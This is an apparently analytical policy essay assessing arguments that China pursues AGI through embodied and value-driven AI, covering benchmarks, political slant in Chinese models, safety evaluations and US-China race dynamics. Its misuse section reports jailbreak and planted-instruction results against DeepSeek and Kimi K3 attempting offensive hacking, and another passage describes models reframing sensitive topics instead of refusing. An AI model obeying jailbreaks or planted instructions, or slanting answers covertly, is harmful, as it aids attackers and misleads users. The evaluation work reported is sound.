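The team also counted papers from January 2022 to September 2025 that used the term in their titles or abstracts and had at least one author in China. The number rose briefly in early 2023, began to climb steadily soon afterward and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University led with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. Nine of the top twelve institutions are in Beijing or Shanghai.

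The top twelve institutions add up to only 199 papers in almost four years, and that total may count papers shared between institutions more than once. Part of the rise may reflect relabeling, since researchers who wrote about "robot learning" in 2022 had good reason to write about "embodied intelligence" by 2025. The search also missed some relevant work. BIGAI is developing a virtual child that learns by exploring its surroundings, but the institute isn't in the top twelve, perhaps because its papers use other terms.

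Hannas and colleagues caution that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI", a point they attribute to Riesenhuber, a co-author of the January report. They add that it is hard to tell how well Chinese teams transfer skills from simulation to the real world.

Both outside studies describe obstacles the robots still face. Chang and colleagues quote the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, as saying that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. A typical one costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, while a Chinese brokerage puts the break-even price at 160,000 yuan. Most of the big Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips or software, and German and Japanese companies supply 90 percent of one kind of precision screw. Robots also need data on touch and space as well as words and images, and this data is scarce and hard to share between machines. The robots shown dancing and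 kickboxing in videos are usually following a script or under remote control. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer add that local governments are deep in debt and may duplicate each other's work. They also say that Chinese developers struggle to get data from the country's factories, which are supposed to be its great advantage.

Time and money could overcome all these obstacles. A bigger problem for the argument is that most of China's embodied AI is not an alternative to LLMs. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer explain that such systems typically use an LLM for language and reasoning, and add modules for sight and movement. UBTech's robots at a Zeekr car factory ran on a model based on DeepSeek's R1. In its 2023 notice, the industry ministry asked for the same arrangement, and Pu Muming, a leading Chinese neuroscientist whom Hannas and colleagues quote, says the LLM "can serve as the brain of the robot". Some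 robots are exceptions, such as a humanoid in Chengdu that relies on several small models. But if LLMs turned out to be unable to lead to AGI, most of China's robots would face the same limit.

### Did LLMs learn to reason?

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues cited a test that can be used to check their first premise. In Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Each puzzle is new, so memorizing old ones does not help. Hannas and colleagues wrote that people solved about 80 percent of the puzzles and the best AI systems about 30 percent.

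That spring, Chollet's group released a harder version, described in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds each, up from 30 in the earlier version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to a result that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted from the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests. AI systems have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

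The next version, ARC-AGI-3, comes closer to what advocates of embodied AI have in mind. It puts the player in a small game without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in one that let it keep its earlier reasoning. In the second setup, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

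The claim about the missing reasoning engine has therefore failed as a forecast. It is less clear whether Astra is still the kind of system that Hannas and colleagues criticized. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits both pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and is rewarded for success. Astra also writes its own tools. When ARC Prize's testers let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and then modeled the moving guards. Even when it couldn't run code, it kept notes in a compact algebra of its own that recorded where things were and what each control did.

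One of the Chinese scientists in the January report endorses the views of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs who has called for years for AI that manipulates explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found these notes "extraordinarily vindicating". He has a point, though Astra needed no separate symbolic module and produced the notes after training that began with predicting text.

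Astra does little to help the case for a public program, whether or not it counts as an LLM. If it does, then LLMs can reason after all. If reinforcement learning and tools make it something else, then American companies moved beyond the LLM monoculture on their own, with their own money. Hannas and colleagues unintentionally come close to the second view when they cite the combination of neural networks and reinforcement learning, which produced the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as a success for brain-inspired AI. By that standard, the best American models of 2026 are already partly brain-inspired.

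### What the models still get wrong

Some of the old complaints hold up better. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and slight variation. About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. The researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already failed, so the sample is hard for models, but a person would hardly ever miss them.

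Other vision tests support the same conclusion. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16 percent of the items went unsolved by all eight models in all three runs, as did 62 percent of the counting items. (Astra was added to the comparison later.) *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted more than 8,500 failures by cause and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to missing things that the picture only implied, and 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Visual tests will turn up visual mistakes, so these shares do not describe AI's faults in general. Still, they give some support to the scientists who say that a model trained on descriptions of the world understands the world poorly. Experience in a body might fix that, but so might better training on images.

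ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI and points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real life mostly lacks. Marcus expects trouble with open-ended tasks for the same reason.

China's best systems have the same strengths and weaknesses, because they are also LLMs. On *HumanSightBench*, Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual skills, and two Chinese models, Qwen-3.8-Max and Seed-Evolving, together came first in seven more. Hannas and colleagues name no Chinese brain-inspired system that competes with models like these.

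### The case for insurance

Hannas and colleagues mix the forecast that LLMs will fall short with a separate argument that relying on a single approach is imprudent even if it will probably succeed, because American developers would be badly placed to switch if it didn't. The second argument requires only a modest chance of failure, so the good results of the past two years don't refute it.

How much the United States should spend on other routes to AGI depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs have a 10 percent chance of stalling short of AGI, and that if they do, a public program started now would have a 5 percent chance of keeping the United States from falling behind. The program then has a 1 in 200 chance of mattering. If it cost $10 billion, it would be worth the money only if falling behind would cost the country more than $2 trillion. Someone who believes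 the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage would easily accept that falling behind would cost that much.

But the 5 percent matters as much as the 10, and Hannas and colleagues hardly discuss it. It depends on whether one of the alternatives works, whether private investors would have paid for it anyway, and how quickly a latecomer could catch up. Companies that have already invested in robots and world models would presumably invest more if LLMs stalled, and much of the Chinese research is in journals that anyone can read. The best reason for the government to start early is that scientists who know both neuroscience and computing take years to train, and companies can't hire them until they have been trained.

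### What the money would buy

Neither report gives a budget, names an agency or lists projects. The recommendation also softened during 2025. In January the authors wanted to "replace the monoculture", but in December they asked the United States and its allies to "consider broader approaches".

The United States has already funded some related research. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began a project in 2016 to map a cubic millimeter of mouse brain and draw lessons for machine learning. The next year, DARPA started one on continual learning. In 2023, the National Science Foundation gave a group led by Columbia University $20 million over five years to connect research on brains and AI. Hannas and colleagues do not discuss these programs, so it is hard to tell what they think is missing. None of the three was an AGI program of the kind they have in mind, but they suggest that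 the monoculture of large language models is mainly in industry.

A sensible program would not fund what companies already pay for. It could fund continual learning, low-power chips and the training of scientists who work across both fields. It could also pay for shared robot data, which every developer needs but none has much reason to give away. Beijing's robot innovation center has already assembled a standardized dataset of this kind, RoboMIND.

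Prizes are another cheap option. The ARC Prize contest limits the computing power that entrants' systems can use. In 2025, the winner solved 24 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25 percent, by Yi-Chia Chen. The four teams that passed 85 percent shared a $150,000 bonus, and all the winning solutions are open for anyone to use.

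## What should be done about the values in Chinese AI, and does this advice feed a race?

Hannas's fourth request, for attention to the values in Chinese AI, grew out of the ideas of Zhu Songchun, who heads BIGAI. Zhu thinks that a general AI should act on built-in values, whereas LLMs act on patterns in data. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, starts from the problem that nobody can list in advance every task a household robot will face. It may come across a crying baby, or a small child may ask it for sharp scissors. The robot has to work out for itself what needs doing, so it must prefer some states of the world to others.

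Peng and colleagues call these preferences "values." In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward a program can expect from a situation while pursuing a particular goal. But Zhu's values are preferences that hold across tasks, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition. The AI combines them with knowledge of cause and effect to choose an action. For example, a hungry monkey wants bananas, knows it can't jump two meters to reach them, and so climbs the tree.

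The Tong Test (*tong* comes from the Chinese for "general") would measure an AI's abilities and values in a simulated world. To test values, the examiners give the AI no goal. They might put a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the AI moves it somewhere safer. Hannas and colleagues list five value dimensions. Two concern the self and two concern social life, each pair with a basic and an advanced level, and the fifth is "group value". The dimensions draw on theories of human needs such as Maslow's hierarchy, and range from physical survival to the values of a group.

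Zhu's showpiece is TongTong, a simulated little girl with her own desires and goals. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk he gave at the machine-learning conference ICLR, puts her intelligence at the level of a child of three or four. That result comes from a test designed by BIGAI, which also built TongTong.

### What Hannas makes of it

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues saw safety benefits for both users and the Party in Zhu's proposal. Users would get an AI that shares their motives, instead of an LLM with rules that developers add afterward. Zhu says that trust between people depends on shared values, and he expects the same of trust in machines. The benefit for the Party would be an AI that doesn't contradict it. Hannas and colleagues think China's rulers fear LLMs because nobody can fully control what the models say. They write that an AGI "driven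 by socialist Party values" would stay within bounds the Party finds comfortable and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

Despite that forecast, the January report makes no recommendation about values. Its only formal recommendations are on monitoring and on other routes to AGI. Four months later, Hannas, Chang and Chou asked the United States to watch one Chinese project closely. In practice, then, the advice on values is to monitor them. The authors don't propose standards for American systems, restrictions on Chinese ones or talks about either.

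### The social simulator in Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues recommend watching a project in Wuhan. In November 2022, Peking University opened an AI institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a computer model of a society that uses the city as its test bed. They pieced this together from Chinese news reports, speeches and a brochure.

| Subject | What the builders say | What Hannas, Chang and Chou infer |
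|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To try out policies on simulated people, give early warning of problems and help run large cities, including by monitoring population flow | The project has grown from support for industry into "a design for total management" |
| Values | The simulator is a "value-driven" form of AGI, unlike LLMs | The values are the Party's |
| Surveillance | It is neither a "city brain" nor a digital copy of a city | The link to China's "safe city" systems is "hard to ignore" |
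| Spread | The brochure shows uses at the scale of communities, cities, and "country and civilization" | Beijing will deploy it elsewhere if it shows promise |

The builders' statements justify some concern about surveillance. One of them, Chen Shuo, described a virtual society of millions of people, and Zhu has said the platform combines data on individuals, groups and public services. Zhu also told Yuan (*Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025) that such simulators could help China explore ways of governing suited to its own conditions.

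Other parts of the account are weaker. Hannas and colleagues say that a funding guide from China's main science foundation confirmed state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote asks for realistic simulations in general and doesn't mention Wuhan. They also treat a simulator at Tsinghua University as a continuation of the work. The title of the Tsinghua paper describes its simulated people as "LLM-driven", so if it is the same project, the simulator depends partly on the technology that Zhu's values were meant to improve on. Zhu said in March 2025 that his approach and large models exist in "symbiosis". The claims that the simulator is accurate all come from people who built or promote such systems, and nobody has yet shown that a model can reliably predict how a large city will respond to a policy.

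### Are Zhu's values the Party's?

In their May report, Hannas and colleagues say that BIGAI's values serve partly to protect the Party's priorities, citing their own January report and the Tong Test paper. The January passage on Party values has no source. In the Tong Test paper, Peng and colleagues say nearly the opposite. They write that the AI should follow the values "of human society, rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations". They also want systems independent of the AI to restrain it.

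Zhu often draws on philosophy when he discusses where values should come from. BIGAI's sponsored article *AI gets a mind of its own* quotes him as saying that Chinese thinking about the heart-mind is essential if AGI is to benefit people. *Making Mathematical Models for the Humanities* suggests giving machines the "conscience" described by Wang Yangming, a Confucian thinker of the Ming dynasty. Confucian ethics is distinct from Party doctrine, though the Party now promotes both.

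Still, scientists writing for an international journal would be unlikely to say they were building an AI for the Party. Zhu sits on the national committee of China's top political advisory body, and a state research program paid for the Tong Test work. The term "group value" also doesn't specify which group counts, so whoever runs the system can decide.

Chinese regulation is better evidence for Hannas's conclusion than anything Zhu has written. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". If one of Zhu's agents talked to the public, it would presumably have to comply, whatever its designers wanted. Johnson likewise expects success in AGI to bind the models to Party-state governance and to shape how China exports them. But the 2023 rule also applies to LLMs, so the Party doesn't need Zhu's design to get its values into AI.

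### Can an LLM have values?

Hannas and colleagues doubted that anyone could train a particular set of values into an LLM, because to an LLM "good" and "bad" are only words to predict. They said developers could correct bad answers and hope that the corrections carried over to new questions. They did not discuss Anthropic's method, in use since 2022, of training a model to judge and revise its answers by a written list of principles. OpenAI adopted a similar method in 2024. Neither method guarantees good behavior in every new situation, but developers are no longer limited to correcting answers one at a time.

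Chinese LLMs are evidence that training can instill a political outlook. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined 128 answers in Chinese to politically sensitive questions, 32 from each of four models. The Party's framing appeared in 94 percent of Qwen's answers and 78 percent of DeepSeek's. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's status to six Chinese models, and all six failed. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English, and R1's written reasoning included a reminder of the "One China principle". Models failed for siding with Beijing on a disputed question, so the test measures loyalty to Beijing better than it measures accuracy.

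The slant is specific to China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics and 100 about American politics, and R1 stood out only on the Chinese topics. At least some of the slant is inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in DeepSeek and Qwen models that corresponds to "Chinese government alignment".

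It is also patchy. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese, but 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *Auditing* found no unusual slant in the copy of R1 that Amazon hosts. In the Taiwan test, a filter on one company's servers rejected some questions before the model could answer.

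This inconsistency gives some support to Hannas and colleagues, who cited a study in which the same LLM made different ethical choices in different languages. Kimi's political answers also vary by language. But the Party mainly needs chatbots to give acceptable answers in Chinese to people in China, and Chinese LLMs already do that fairly well. That weakens the argument that Beijing needs a different kind of AI to stay in control.

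Control may also be getting harder to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models partly on images that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. As its title suggests, models are moving from refusing to discuss sensitive subjects to reframing them. Users who would notice a refusal may not recognize a slanted answer.

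### Safety from misuse

Chinese models have done worse than American ones on protection against misuse. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The US government has a stake in these results, but others can repeat the tests because DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download.

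*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so these scores don't show which models are more cautious.

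Political censorship can look like safety. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence operations, and Chinese models helped less often than most Western ones. The researchers then tested 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. They concluded that censorship partly explained the two Chinese developers' results.

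China has organizations that work on AI safety. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies an industry ministry think tank that runs evaluations, the Shanghai AI Lab, which does technical research, and TC260, a national committee that writes standards. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a pivotal step in China's governance of advanced AI.

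Outsiders can easily misread their work because Chinese has one word for both "safety" and "security", as Hannas and Chang told senators in December 2023. TC260's requirements for generative AI list content that violates core socialist values as the first risk. An American analyst who reads that a Chinese laboratory is working on AI "safety" has to find out whether the laboratory is trying to prevent cyberattacks or criticism of the Party. This is a good reason to have people who read Chinese do the monitoring, which is probably the most useful thing that could come of Hannas's interest in values.

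### The charge that this feeds a race

If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting lead, any time spent on safety helps its rival. A company that wants fewer rules can then present its own interests as the nation's. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work, citing competition from China. Ó hÉigeartaigh says in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing, while China puts long-term development first. On this view, Hannas's warnings give scholarly support to a race that is mostly among those companies, and China may then join out of fear.

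Hannas's own words give the charge some support. In the December 2023 statement, Hannas and Chang wrote that ceding a first-mover advantage to China held "as much danger to the United States", and arguably to all humanity, as "the AI safety issue itself narrowly defined". In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues took DeepSeek's success as confirmation that the two countries were in a race to AGI, and warned that the United States might be "out-competed" while it focused on AI's dangers.

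The 2023 ranking depends heavily on values. Hannas and Chang gave three reasons for it: China's goal of surpassing the United States in AI, its embrace of AGI, and the aim of its top AI scientists to give their creations Chinese values. To support the third, a claim about China's top scientists, they cited their own study of one institute, BIGAI. They also did not show that an AGI with Chinese values would be as dangerous as one that nobody controls. A reader can strongly dislike the Party's values and still think that losing control of AI would be worse.

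### The calibration problem

Hannas and Chang's best reply is in the same statement. They accepted as reasonable three colleagues' view that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down for a while for safety, but asked how long that lead would last. Nobody knew, because nobody was tracking China properly. They called this the "calibration problem", meaning the difficulty of deciding how fast to develop AI, and at what risk, without knowing how fast a rival is moving. Better data, they said, would let a country avoid running "faster than needed".

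Estimates of the American lead in LLMs differ enough to matter. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate that its V4 model trails the best models by three to six months. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If American developers paused while Chinese ones continued at their usual speed, each month of pause would shorten the lead by a month, whether it started at three months or eight.

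| American pause | If the lead is 3 months | If the lead is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Level with China | US 5 months ahead |
| 6 months | China 3 months ahead | US 2 months ahead |
| 9 months | China 6 months ahead | China 1 month ahead |

An official who refuses to fall behind, and doesn't know whether the lead is three months or eight, can't risk a pause of more than three. Learning that the lead is eight months would allow five more months of safety work. But an official who had assumed eight months and learned it was three would shorten the pause. Monitoring can therefore lead one government to slow down and another to speed up.

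This arithmetic is simplified. Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably slow down if those models stopped improving, so a pause might shrink the American lead by less than the table shows. But a lead in LLMs would mean little if China were close to AGI by another route. The estimates come from tests of released models and from DeepSeek itself, not from a new monitoring center.

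The example bears on a proposal from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If China did not wait too, one 90-day wait would use up a three-month lead but only part of an eight-month one. Three such waits, one before each new generation, would use up the longer lead as well.

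### When would monitoring calm a race?

Good information calms a race when people have been imagining something worse than the truth. The writer of Geopolitechs thinks that some Americans tell stories of a secret program like the Manhattan Project because the Chinese government says so little about AGI. Careful monitoring could show that there was no sign of such a program, though it couldn't prove that none existed.

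The Cold War shows that intelligence can correct an exaggerated fear of a rival, but also that an arms buildup can continue after the fear fades. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American intelligence had established that the Soviets had only a few. The fear faded, but the United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, because by then the program had other supporters.

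Monitoring would speed up a race if it showed that the lead was small, or if it produced repeated false alarms, as the watchboard might. Much would depend on who saw the results. If the center published all its findings, including the unremarkable ones, outsiders could check a company's claims about China. If only officials and contractors saw them, frightening findings would be more likely to leak than unremarkable ones.

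Monitoring could also help the two countries check each other's promises, a use that Hannas and Chang did not mention in 2023. Open sources can reveal new data centers, hiring, purchases and published research. They are much worse at revealing what a company does with a model it hasn't released, which is what Amodei's waiting period would limit. Checking whether China observed a similar rule would therefore take inspections, access to company records or secret intelligence.

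This does not matter much yet in the US-China talks. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September. Days later, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Governments can warn each other about accidents without knowing who is ahead, though monitoring might catch an accident that one side had hidden.

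In November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on basic safety limits, just after Washington tightened its chip export controls. The same day, Euronews ran a less hopeful headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If the guardrails ever limit the pace of development, each side will need to know whether the other is complying. China already has a large organization for reading American research, so the United States would start out knowing less about the other side's work.
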